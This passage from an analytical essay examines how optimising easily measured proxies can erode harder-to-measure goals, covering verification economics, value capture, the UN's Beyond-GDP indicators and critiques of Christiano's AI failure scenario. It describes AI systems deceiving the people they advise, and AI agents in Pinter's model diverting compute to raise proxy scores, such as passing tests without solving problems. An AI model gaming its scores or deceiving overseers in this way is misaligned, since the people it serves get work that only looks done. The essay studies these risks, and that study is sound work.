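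They call the extreme case the "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while people get less of what they wanted and lose control of what machines are doing. This resembles Christiano's world of excellent figures and powerless residents. But the equations don't produce the apparent boom, because the model's output includes only people's work and verified machine work, and subtracts the waste. It is plausible that official statistics would count the counterfeit work as growth, but that claim appears only in the prose.

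Catalini and colleagues also expect the illusion to end suddenly, unlike Christiano, who describes a slow loss of control that people barely notice. Their examples include the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped drive buyers and sellers out of the American stock market within minutes, and the 2021 collapse of Zillow's home-buying business, after the property company's pricing model overvalued houses. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray quotes Catalini's explanation that such failures happen because the debt builds up behind the scenes and "at some point, it'll come due." If it does, people will find out that the measures were wrong, which would be painful but would give them a chance to change course.

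The alternative is the "Augmented Economy", in which firms expand machine work only as fast as people can verify it. This would require simulated practice for junior workers, tools that condense a machine's behaviour for experts to review, and laws that make firms pay for the damage their machines do. In an interview with Farsight, *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini added that people may eventually need brain-computer interfaces to keep up. Using one AI to check another would be cheaper, but he and his colleagues think it would mostly produce false confidence, because similar systems make similar mistakes.

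### Why unmeasured work may pay better

For decades economists have described technology as "skill-biased", meaning that it raises the pay of educated workers relative to others. Catalini and colleagues predict *measurability-biased technical change*, in which pay for any task that machines can measure falls toward the cost of running the machine, however much training the task used to require. Catalini told Farsight that financial modelling, medical triage and legal due diligence are vulnerable.

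As machines do more of the measured work, work that nobody can measure becomes more valuable, at least for a time. In the model, the two kinds of work are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. If they have equal weight, their combined contribution is the square root of their product, as with the pupils who needed both kinds of teaching. Starting from one unit of each, if machines raise measured work to 100 units, the combined contribution rises from 1 to 10. The value of a little more unmeasured work rises from 0.5 to 5 per unit, while the value of a little more measured work falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Economists call a related pattern Baumol's effect.

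If pay matches these values, unmeasured work earns half of the total both before and after machines arrive, which seems to count against the claim that those who pursue measurable goals gain a growing share of resources. But the constant share comes from the formula, which Catalini and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to work with. If measured work could fully replace unmeasured work, the total would be their sum, and unmeasured work's share would fall from half to about one percent after machines arrived. The model can't show which case is closer to the truth, because the result depends on which formula is chosen.

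Higher pay for unmeasured work also doesn't mean that society will have more friendship or wisdom. In the model, unmeasured work consists mainly of directing machines and checking what they do. Catalini and colleagues discuss other things that people might pay more for, including live theatre, handmade goods and mentoring. But they expect much of this demand to come from a desire for status, so it wouldn't clearly show that people value these things for their own sake.

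The higher pay may not last either. Once someone can measure a task, machines can take it over and its pay collapses. Catalini told Farsight that people who count on taste or judgement to protect their jobs are mostly fooling themselves, because AI keeps turning text, images and behaviour into data. He made exceptions for frontier research, for fields such as politics that depend on agreement between people, and for people who help others decide what is worth caring about. He may be right that machines will soon be able to score taste, but if the score is a poor proxy, which it may be, a firm that automates the score will not have automated taste.

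### What the 2026 model assumes

Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. In a real economy, all of these would respond to automation. For example, a firm that lost a lawsuit over unchecked work would raise its verification budget, and if wages fell, some tasks would no longer be worth automating. The paper discusses several such responses but doesn't solve for them together. It only sketches its results on wages and on the Hollow and Augmented economies, and leaves the full treatment to a later version.

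The prediction that the gap will widen follows largely from the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that growing computing power makes automation cheaper, while verification depends on human experience, which grows slowly or shrinks. If AI tools made checking cheaper as quickly as they made work cheaper, the gap might not widen. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that help human checkers, but they assume that AI checkers' mistakes greatly speed up the drift from what people intended. Experiments are needed to measure how badly AI checkers fail, which probably varies from task to task.

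Their definitions also make the bottleneck hard to remove. When a machine can run a check, such as an automatic test of a program, they reclassify that check as ordinary machine work. Human verification then means only the checks machines can't run, so there is always a human bottleneck unless no such checks remain.

The paper does not estimate the model's parameters from data or test its predictions. It cites other research on junior hiring and AI-written code, which shows that parts of its argument are plausible. Researchers could test the model by examining whether pay has fallen more in easily measured jobs than in other jobs that need equal training, or whether firms check less where results take longer to appear.

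### Incentives and costs

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the unmeasured work doesn't get done because a bonus draws the worker away from it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, which doesn't depend on a bonus, machines may produce a great deal of work on a task that nobody can measure properly, but people can't afford to check whether it is any good. An employer can solve the first problem by paying a fixed wage. Solving the second requires cheaper checking, or a law that makes firms pay for bad results.

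The fixed wage is also harder to use with machines. It works for the teacher because the teacher would do ten hours of good work anyway and is happy to divide them as the school asks. An AI system that developers have trained entirely on scores may not do any good work without them. An intent-aligned system would try to do what the school wanted, as the teacher does, but a school that wanted only higher test scores would still get twelve hours of test preparation.

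## The view that measures change what people value

In the economic models, a school that wants curious pupils keeps wanting them, whatever bonus it offers its teachers. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) thinks people's values are less stable. In his view, people who live with a simple measure often come to care about the measure itself, and then stop noticing what it leaves out. If he is right, the main harm is to values, and it can happen even where nobody cheats and everybody meets their targets.

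### How value capture happens

A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, which the Fitbits didn't measure.

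He calls this *value capture*. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, give them a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Value capture happens when they adopt this version unchanged and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

The definition excludes someone who learns to love jazz from a friend and ten years later loves it in her own way, because she has adapted the value to herself. It also excludes someone who counts steps to feel healthier and checks after a few months whether he does, because he still controls the proxy he is using. A captured walker keeps going to reach his step count even when his knees hurt. He may not notice the change, because people can go on describing their values as they did before. An academic may say throughout her career that she wants truth and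 understanding while judging each of her articles by how often it is cited.

Nguyen's fullest example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them, the schools had different missions. Some prepared students for corporate law and others served their local communities, so applicants had to work out what they wanted. The ranking depends mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. Schools that kept unusual missions fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually gave up their distinct missions.

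The administrators may have kept their own values and simply responded to incentives. The applicants are a better example of capture, because most seemed to assume that they should go to the "best" school and that the ranking determined which school was best. But employers look at the ranking too, so an applicant who follows it may just want a job. Espeland and Sauder observed the applicants in online discussions, where it is hard to tell whether someone has that motive or has taken on a new value.

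### Why simple measures spread

In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter asked why governments and managers came to prefer numbers to expert judgement. He argued that numbers are most useful among people who have little reason to trust one another, because a number means the same thing to a stranger as to a friend. Nguyen retells one of Porter's examples. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide gave them all roughly the same living, whereas ten acres each might have left some of them hungry. But only local people knew the soil and the weather well enough to say how big a hide was, so a distant king had to take their word for it, while he could send anybody to measure an acre. As government became more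 centralised, rulers switched to acres, although acreage was a worse guide to what the land was worth to a family.

In *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott similarly argues that large organisations, companies as well as governments, can manage only what they can record in a standard form. They therefore simplify whatever they govern until it is *legible*, meaning that officials far away can read it. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) summarises his best-known case, the scientific forestry that began in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees at precise intervals, which made the wood easier to measure and more profitable. They also cleared the undergrowth. Timber production and tax revenue rose, and other countries copied the method for the next century. But without fallen leaves and varied plants, the soil deteriorated, and storms and disease did more damage. After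 several generations the forests began to die, and foresters had to bring in fertiliser and insecticide and even reintroduce birds and insects.

The foresters in Scott's case never stopped wanting timber, so they knew something was wrong when the trees died. Scott describes what officials fail to see, and Nguyen adds that the people they govern may start to see themselves in the same way. A teacher can tailor comments to a future nurse or a future journalist, but an admissions officer can't sort thousands of comments in a spreadsheet, so schools reduce each student's work to grades and average them. A student who comes to think of her education as her grade average has adopted a value that administrators designed for sorting applications.

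Nguyen offers several reasons why such numbers often influence people outside work as well. We tend to believe whatever we can take in easily, and most people find numbers easy. A shared number also saves us from explaining ourselves. It is easier to tell a stranger that your university came tenth than to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting on a bleak day. Clear scores are also enjoyable, as they are in games, a comparison Nguyen develops in the book *The Score* (January 2026). According to the Publishers Weekly review, keeping score makes players more creative but makes institutions rigid.

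### Why consent doesn't remove the harm

People often buy a Fitbit because they want to care more about walking, and it usually works. Nguyen accepts this and doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to buying clothes off the rack, which saves time but gives a worse fit.

Nguyen's case for goals that fit the person draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram. People try out a goal, live with it for a while, and treat their interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he began as most beginners do, by trying to advance up a shared scale of difficulty, and he was miserable. He then started looking for the most elegant climbs and doing them as delicately as he could, and he came home feeling restored. He could make this change because he was free to adjust his goal. A Fitbit owner can't adjust what the device counts, and an applicant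 can't adjust the magazine's formula. They have to accept all of the measure or none of it, as with a software licence.

Scoring well doesn't help either, because a score doesn't show how well the measure fits the person. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, Nguyen spent ten years in philosophy, where everybody talked about journal rankings, and came to assume that success meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his writing that he nearly quit.

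A difficulty with this argument is that some captured people are thriving. Nguyen himself says that a person who lives for money can be wholehearted and full of energy. If boredom is evidence that a value fits badly, enthusiasm should be evidence that it fits well, so the argument gives such a person little reason to change. The argument works better as a claim about people in general. Institutions design measures to suit their own record-keeping, so it is mostly luck when one also suits a particular person's life.

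### The case for better measures

Porter's example can also support the other side. Whoever decides the size of a hide can give his cousin a large one, and a soldier who suspects this has no way to prove it. If the king promises ten acres instead, the soldier can measure them himself. People often have good reasons not to trust local experts, and outsiders can use numbers to check on the experts.

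Numbers can also expose neglect. *Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, includes figures on partner violence and on unpaid housework and care because governments have tended to overlook both. It seems unlikely that the women affected would be better off without these figures.

On this view, bad measures should be replaced with better ones. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits measurement with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education, though he gives no figures. He thinks designers can prevent many failures by imagining how people will cheat a measure before they introduce it. They can also combine several measures, keep some secret, choose among them at random, or settle the criteria only after the work is done. If a teacher gives marks for asking questions, pupils will ask a lot of pointless ones, but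 they can't do this if they don't know what earns marks. But people tend to regard secret criteria as unfair, and a soldier can't use a secret measure to check on the king's officials.

Most of these remedies are for people who know the real goal and are trying to get around it. Manheim also mentions managers who forget that the measure and the goal differ, which is much closer to value capture. Keeping the measure secret might protect such managers, since they can't come to value a number they never see, but then they would also get no guidance from it.

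Nguyen doubts that better design can solve the problem, because a large organisation needs narrow, fixed measures, and those same features make them bad personal values. He thinks this is true even when people choose the measures themselves. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, the humanities departments joined together to resist budget cuts and agreed to push for 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work, but no one could have tracked it over the years as the departments' representatives changed.

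He therefore wants to limit where shared measures apply, which he calls "value federalism". Countries should agree on common targets for carbon emissions and vaccination, because coordination there is worth the drawbacks. Fitness, music and family life gain much less from a common standard, and people should work those out for themselves or in small groups. This proposal seems sensible and concedes a good deal to the defenders of measurement, but it doesn't explain how to keep the large-scale measures from spreading to other areas.

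### A UN plan to supplement GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, is probably the most influential measure of all. Felice (2015), in *The Misty Grail*, reviewed what he considered the three most successful alternatives and found that none had replaced it. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts to recommend a limited set of indicators that countries could use alongside GDP. A year later the group proposed 31, in four parts:

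| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, share of people who say most people can be trusted |

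Several of these put numbers on things governments have seldom measured. The loneliness figure, for example, is the share of people who say they felt lonely for a lot of the previous day. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that social cohesion involves more than this figure measures, and that no metric can meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances.

The 31 indicators have no weights, so they can't show whether a country is better off overall if loneliness falls while inequality rises. The group recommended developing a few headline numbers for this purpose, but its members couldn't agree on which ones. One option they considered was to adjust household income for inequality. They didn't specify a formula, but suppose, for example, that inequality runs from 0 to 1, the reference level is 0.4, and statisticians multiply income by (1 − inequality) / (1 − 0.4). A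 country with an average income of $18,000 and inequality of 0.3 then scores 21,000. A richer country, with an average income of $21,000 and inequality of 0.5, scores 17,500.

The other option would also reduce a country's score when its health, environment or other results fell below a benchmark. Somebody would then have to decide how much a year of life is worth relative to clean air. The Human Development Index, an older UN measure, gives its dimensions equal weight, which the group calls transparent but essentially arbitrary. For the new index, the group would rather base the weights on people's preferences. Researchers have estimated these preferences for health, but not yet for some other dimensions. The group has so far produced a list of indicators but no index. In *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who advised the group, argues that the choice of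 index should determine which indicators go on the list.

The group wants governments to set up national versions by 2027 and use them in their budgets. The UN would publish an annual report on every country, and journalists would quote the new figures alongside GDP. International lenders would consider them when deciding which countries get cheap loans. In November 2026 the United Nations (2026) announced a new round of talks leading toward negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Member states still disagreed about whether to have one headline number, several or none.

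### When the better measure becomes a target

The UN's Human Development Index suggests how governments may respond to the new indicators. Nguyen, drawing on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, writes that the committee behind the index published it with a long report, which warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Most people ignored the report, and governments around the world became intent on improving their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. If lenders adopt the new indicators, governments will also have money at stake.

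A government that tries to climb the ranking by keeping more children in school has probably still done them some good, and more than if it had pursued GDP alone. But it has no reason to consider whatever the better measure leaves out. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while she spends fewer hours with people she loves and has fewer people to call when she is ill. They also note that chatbot companions may relieve loneliness for a while. A government that cared only about the UN's loneliness figure could give a chatbot to every lonely citizen. The figure might well improve while some of those citizens would see even less of their friends.

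Ruan and colleagues propose their own measure, Return on Flourishing. It is the change in people's well-being on six dimensions, weighted as society chooses, divided by the resources spent. They add minimum levels so that a large gain on one dimension can't make up for a serious loss on another. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI and gets 15 percent more output and 12 percent fewer errors, but its staff lose autonomy and find less meaning in their work. Under their proposal, the company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

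Minimum levels would stop a company from openly trading its employees' well-being for output, but not from raising the well-being figures without improving well-being. One suggested indicator of spiritual well-being is the percentage of people who practise mindfulness, which an employer could raise to 100 by making mindfulness classes compulsory.

A list of 31 indicators is harder to game than a single number, and people are less likely to become attached to it. But on Nguyen's account, people adopt measures because they are simple and easy to share, which is also much of why GDP has lasted. People consulted by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. A headline number simple enough to displace GDP would probably also be simple enough to change what people value.

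### If nobody is left to object

The investors in Christiano's story still want to change the world, so their advisers have to deceive them. Value capture would make the deception unnecessary, because investors who had come to value growth for its own sake wouldn't try to spend the proceeds on anything else.

Such a change in values would also undermine the solution in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the school offers no bonus for test scores because its governors know that discussion matters. After twenty years of league tables, the governors may have forgotten why they cared about discussion. Even if they withdrew a bonus, teachers might go on preparing pupils for the test, because by then they would think of that as teaching.

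Asking people wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. The UN's list includes life satisfaction, and the group would like to base the weights in its index on people's preferences. But people who have come to want the things the measure counts may well say they are satisfied and give those things a high weight.

It is uncertain how far this could go. Misery and boredom can alert people to a bad value, much as dying trees alerted the foresters. They alerted Nguyen, who gave up on the rankings and went back to what he was curious about. Most people whose values are captured at work also have friends and relatives whose values aren't. But when Nguyen discusses whether people can stop playing somebody else's game, near the end of *The Score*, he says, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

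It may be hardest for the young. A lawyer who applied before the rankings existed can remember choosing a school in another way, but today's applicants have always had rankings. Nguyen's definition includes people who adopt a measure before they have worked out their own values, and these people have nothing to compare it with. If each generation grew up with more of these measures, fewer people would be able to object, even if nobody changed their mind. The law school research makes this plausible for one profession, but finding out whether it is happening to a society would take studies of whole populations over several generations.

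## The view that markets and governments correct bad measures

Many institutions may be too slow and set in their ways to pursue any number to a destructive extreme. Richard Ngo, who had questioned Christiano about competition, made this point in 2021 in a reply to the first half of *What failure looks like*. He later noted that he no longer fully endorsed this part of his essay, because it seemed to misread Christiano. Ngo had taken the danger to be narrow AI tools that competition forces people to use. Christiano answered that he hadn't meant to single out narrow tools and wasn't assuming fiercer competition. Ngo's points about institutions still matter, because Christiano's story depends on institutions failing whatever kind of AI they use.

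### Why institutions might resist

Ngo starts from two expectations about new technology. The first is that it usually does more good than harm. Google designed its search engine mainly around easily measured goals, yet it has made finding things out far easier. Ngo expects AI to similarly help people steer society by translating, speeding up research and giving policymakers better information.

The second expectation is that people will stop harmful uses of technology. Ngo considers this less reliable than the first, since many harmful uses continue. But Christiano describes harm on an unprecedented scale, so Ngo expects unprecedented support for preventing it.

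Markets and governments can correct a bad measure only if people notice the harm, and in Christiano's story people have only a vague sense that something is wrong. Ngo replies that an automated economy should be easier to understand than today's, because planners could track many more numbers and analyse them with better tools. His reply is convincing for harms like hunger or unemployment, but less convincing for a loss of wisdom or friendship, which planners could miss however many numbers they had.

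Ngo also asks what would push people to pursue measures so hard. A police department would need a strong reason to give an AI system enough power to deceive and coerce citizens against the department's wishes. Legislators might give it one if voters watched them closely enough, but Ngo suggests that voters barely scrutinise laws. Politicians also ignore most of economists' advice on raising GDP, so they are hardly maximising it.

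Firms have slack too. When Ngo wrote, the biggest technology companies held cash reserves of up to several hundred billion dollars, so they could afford to pass up a profitable but dangerous opportunity. Governments can punish even the largest companies, and they already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent harms much smaller than those Christiano predicts. Ngo does expect a race to the bottom in a few areas, such as addictive news feeds, but he doesn't think most companies depend on those areas.

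Ngo sees the economy as running mainly on innovation, which is hard to measure. A typewriter company that cut its costs to the minimum would still have lost its customers to word processors. Rapid progress in AI should make innovation more important, and it would also make old data obsolete, so companies would have less to learn from through trial and error. Ngo thinks companies would be more likely to make their operations as efficient as possible if technology stagnated.

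Finally, he sees no reason why millions of systems with simple goals should all push society in the same direction. Their effects might mostly cancel out. This is plausible for direct rivals, such as two campaigns that each persuade a thousand voters to switch sides. But voters still receive twice as many messages as they would from one campaign. Systems with different goals can also share an interest, as Christiano's do when they all oppose reform.

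### Do organisations answer to reality?

In the comments on his essay, Ngo argued that pursuing easily measured goals helps an organisation only if its success depends on people who look at those measures. Otherwise, its success depends on actual results. A company that pursues revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues growth it can sustain. A company that does everything to keep customers this month will lose them in the long run. An organisation whose staff hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose staff think usefully.

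Christiano replied that making money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are also easily measured goals. A company that discovers it is losing customers after a year can correct its measure by replacing monthly retention with another measure, yearly retention. Christiano thinks firms benefit greatly from the way their short-term measures lead to longer-term ones. He also thinks charities seem better at pursuing goals with a clear bottom line, including attracting donors.

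Both can be right, because they are discussing different errors. A company loses money when its monthly figures are a bad guide to its profits. But if profit is a bad guide to whether its customers live well, the company loses money only if the customers notice and go elsewhere. A newspaper that chases clicks may lose subscribers and change its ways, but it will change toward whatever keeps subscribers, who may or may not want to be well informed.

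Braganza similarly points out that economists often assume firms with badly designed bonuses lose out to firms with better ones, so the schemes that survive are probably sensible. This reasoning depends on the market rewarding the right things. If profit is itself an imperfect measure of what society wants, it is unclear what broader competition would eliminate societies that rely on it too much.

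Ngo concedes one worrying case, where an organisation depends on politicians who see only easily measured results. He thinks the pressure is weak even there, because politicians are so inattentive. But the case covers much of what people care about most, because schools, police forces and many hospitals and charities get their money from somebody other than the people they serve. A ministry that funds schools, for example, sees the test results but not the dull lessons that pupils sit through.

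Christiano was mainly concerned that people's share of influence could shrink even if AI helped them to reason better. Ngo objected that somebody could have written the same about human muscles a few centuries ago, and that Christiano needed to show that the harms would outweigh the benefits. Christiano answered that physical power serves any long-term goal about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others. His answer depends on AI continuing to favour measurable goals, and Ngo doubts that really capable AI will do so.

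### Dantzig's diet

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best solution to problems written as linear equations and limits. He later used it to plan his own diet. After carefully gathering data on foods, he told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first one included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar, and the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

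The LessWrong user Grue_Slinky presents this view in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post from the end of the 2010s that makes three objections to Christiano. The first is that history offers little support for his argument. People try a new method on everything, notice where it fails, and stop using it there. Someone in 1950 might have worried that the age of the algorithm would make people forget love, honour and justice, but people have mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and they still value those things.

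Dantzig's diet was easy to reject, though, because it was absurd and he was the one who would have had to eat it. A diet that did slight harm over thirty years would have been much harder to reject, especially if somebody else had been eating it. One commenter pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, while newer systems act on the world before anyone has checked what they will do. The history of computing is still reassuring about obvious mistakes, which probably include most early mistakes.

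Grue_Slinky's second objection is that by the end of the 2010s there was no particular sign of the failure Christiano described, even though people were already using a lot of machine learning. One reply was that AI still had only a minor effect on the economy, and that the failure would require AI to run most of it. Another cited the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thought that social media algorithms were already changing people's opinions to make their clicks more predictable. AI has spread much further since then, so the first reply is weaker now, and a continued lack of evidence would support the objection more strongly.

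The third objection is that there is no clear reason to single out ease of measurement from the other things that make a task easy or hard for machine learning. The amount of data also matters. GDP is easy to measure, but a country has at most a few hundred figures for it, far too few to train a system on. Machine learning in 2019 was also relatively weak at working out causes. Grue_Slinky suspected that someone could pick one of these weaknesses and write an equally frightening story about it. A commenter answered that AI would probably overcome the other weaknesses, and that doing what people mean instead of what they measure was most likely to remain a problem. The case for singling out measurability depends on that forecast.

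### Baumol's effect

Society may not need to correct its measures if cheap widgets leave people with more to spend on other things. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained why this might or might not happen. He divided the economy into activities in which output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities in which it hardly rises at all. Somebody buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of labour went into it, but a half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and an audience would object if they tried to reduce it.

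Wages in the two kinds of work tend to rise together, because otherwise musicians would eventually leave for the factories. Suppose output per hour in factories grows by 2 percent a year and all wages grow at the same rate. The labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same, but the cost of performing the quintet rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years, because the musicians are paid more for the same work.

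What people then buy depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how readily they switch to whatever has become cheaper. An elasticity of 2 means that if widgets become 1 percent cheaper relative to care, the ratio of widgets to care that people buy rises by about 2 percent. If the elasticity is constant and people begin by spending equally on both, then:

spending on widgets / spending on care = (relative price of widgets)^(1 − elasticity)

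A hypothetical economy has 100 hours of labour. At first an hour produces either one widget or one hour of care, and people buy 50 of each. Machines then let workers make ten widgets an hour, so the price of a widget relative to an hour of care falls to a tenth of what it was.

| | Widgets' share of spending | Widgets | Hours of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 24% | 240 | 76 |
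| After, elasticity 1 | 50% | 500 | 50 |
| After, elasticity 2 | 91% | 909 | 9 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people get nearly five times as many widgets and 50% more care, which is the result that someone who welcomes cheap widgets should hope for. With an elasticity of 2, care almost disappears, even though nobody was forced to give it up.

The elasticity may change. Cheaper washing machines probably free up time and money for visits with friends, because a washing machine can't replace a visit. A chatbot companion can to some extent, and the elasticity will rise as it gets better at this. Cheap products therefore threaten unmeasured goods most when they imitate those goods.

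Baumol himself argued that services with growing costs may decline and perhaps vanish unless people insist on having them or governments subsidise them. His proof, which assumes an elasticity of 1, shows only that these services shrink relative to manufactured goods, as in the third row of the table, where the hours of care don't fall. But he also gave examples of actual decline: theatres were selling fewer tickets, hardly anybody was building stately homes, and handmade furniture had become a luxury. He expected amateurs to take over some of these activities, often with worse results, and feared that unbalanced growth would end many others that make life richer.

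Baumol wrote that other services were growing, with retailing employing a rising share of American workers and higher education taking a rising share of income per head. He said he had examined the data, but he didn't publish them in the paper. More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites research by Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller that attributes about a third of the movement of labour into services to better machines. Computers have also become far cheaper and are now widespread, but since 1985 information technology has made up only roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of the value the American economy produces. So even very rapid growth in this measurable output has not led it to dominate the economy's spending.

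Jones and Tonetti's own model is about tasks in production, not what consumers want. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1, so the scarcest task limits everything else, as a shortage of drivers limits a firm with a thousand lorries. In their preliminary simulation, if AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, because people still do some of the tasks slowly. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last of those tasks and scarcity no longer protects people's work.

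### What the money buys

More spending on services need not mean more of the things nobody can measure. Baumol divided activities by how fast their output per hour could grow. Retailing was one of his main examples of a slow activity, yet its sales are about as easy to measure as anything in the economy. He described a shift toward work that needs people, and only some of that work provides unmeasured goods.

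Baumol argued that families were willing to pay higher fees because a degree was becoming a requirement for many attractive jobs. Those families were at least partly buying a certificate, and their spending would have risen even if students had learned nothing extra. Baumol also observed that people often judge the quality of teaching by class size, which measures how much labour goes in. Braganza lists profit and the number of patients among the proxies for hospitals. If a country doubles its spending on hospitals, the spending figures alone can't show whether the money bought better health or more procedures.

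To find out, researchers would have to compare the spending with results that nobody was paying for. If spending on schools rose and former pupils read more books at forty, this would be some evidence that the schools were providing more education, but it would be hard to tell if only test scores rose.

Friendship mostly doesn't appear in spending figures. An evening with friends takes as long as it ever did, and when wages rise, people who could have worked that evening give up more pay for it. They can also afford to work less. Baumol's reasoning doesn't show which effect is stronger, because that depends on how much people value the evening compared with what the extra pay would buy.

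The effect is also harder on people with less money. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review of the model, discusses what society can do when inequality grows and poorer people can't afford increasingly expensive personal services. Governments can pay for the services, but their own costs rise in the same way. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models public budgets under automation, higher wages make public services more expensive under both assumptions it tests about how tasks combine. A rich society's factories now produce more than enough to pay for this, but voters have to agree to higher taxes. They may refuse if they see the rising cost as waste, which is how Baumol thought people tended to see the rising cost of city governments.

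### Prices as a check on AI

Markets might also restrain AI systems directly. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that give computing power to AI agents. The agents can use it for the firm's real work or divert it to raising a proxy score, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. When they divert more, less useful machine work gets done, and firms want fewer workers to work alongside it. Wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful machine work more profitable. Because the agents value the firm's profit as well as the score, they then have a reason to divert less.

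Suppose an agent that has diverted b units gains 10 / (1 + b) per unit from diverting slightly more, and useful work earns 2 per unit. The agent stops diverting at four units, because 10 / 5 = 2. If lower wages raise the return on useful work to 2.5, the agent stops at three units, because 10 / 4 = 2.5.

But diversion can also make a disaster more likely, and Pinter assumes that a disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. If there is a 40 percent chance of losing half of all income, firms can expect to keep only 80 percent of their profits. The return on useful work falls from 2.5 back to 2, and the agent diverts four units again. In the full model, diversion can raise the risk of disaster, which in turn leads to more diversion, so the same economy may settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

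Pinter asked several leading AI models for plausible values to put into his equations, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, as he more or less acknowledges, because measuring what AI agents value would take careful work with data. He also finds that governments could easily get their corrections wrong. In his example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it is applied to one industry and worse off if it is applied to the other.

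Pinter treats profit as what the owners really want, so the price mechanism in his model corrects machines that neglect profit. Even a perfectly disciplined machine would serve only profit, so the mechanism does not correct owners who neglect everything else.

### Competitors who care about the real goal

As mentioned earlier, Braganza's simulation found that people's concern for a shared goal slows the drift toward a proxy. It also shows how competition affects the people who have that concern. The simulation ranks 100 competitors, such as scientists, by a proxy. Each has some talent, chooses how hard to work, and has learned a way of working that serves the proxy, the goal or some mixture of the two. Those who score below a cutoff may lose their places to newcomers, who each copy a successful competitor's way of working with small random changes.

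Braganza first ran the simulation with competitors who cared only about winning. When competition was mild, those whose methods served the goal could keep up by working harder. When only the top tenth were safe, these competitors tended to be the ones who gave up, even if they were very talented. Some of the losers contributed more to the goal than many of the winners.

His formulas show why. Suppose three scientists each have a talent of 10 and need a score of 10 to keep their jobs. The strain of their work is the square of the effort divided by talent. The proxy is fairly good, so work aimed entirely at either the proxy or the true goal still advances the other about 70 percent as much.

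| Aim of the scientist's methods | Effort needed | Strain | Contribution to the goal | Contribution minus strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proxy | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| Halfway between | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.0 | −1.7 |
| Only the goal | 14.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | −5.9 |

The scientist who works only for the goal contributes twice as much as the one who works only for the proxy, but with twice the strain. If scientists don't care about the goal, the method in the first row is the easiest way to survive. If they value each unit of contribution as much as they dislike each unit of strain, the compromise is the best of the three, as the last column shows by measuring how they feel about the work apart from the reward for keeping their jobs. Scientists who care this much find work aimed purely at the proxy too pointless to put enough energy into, so in the simulation methods of that kind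 tend to die out and the drift stops partway.

In the simulation, how far the drift went in the long run depended mainly on how good the proxy was and how much people cared. Fiercer competition sped up the drift but barely changed where it ended. If this is true outside the simulation, the slack that Ngo describes will give institutions more time but won't change where they end up. A different kind of freedom did help. When Braganza let competitors choose their own methods instead of inheriting them, the drift stopped roughly twice as far from pure pursuit of the proxy.

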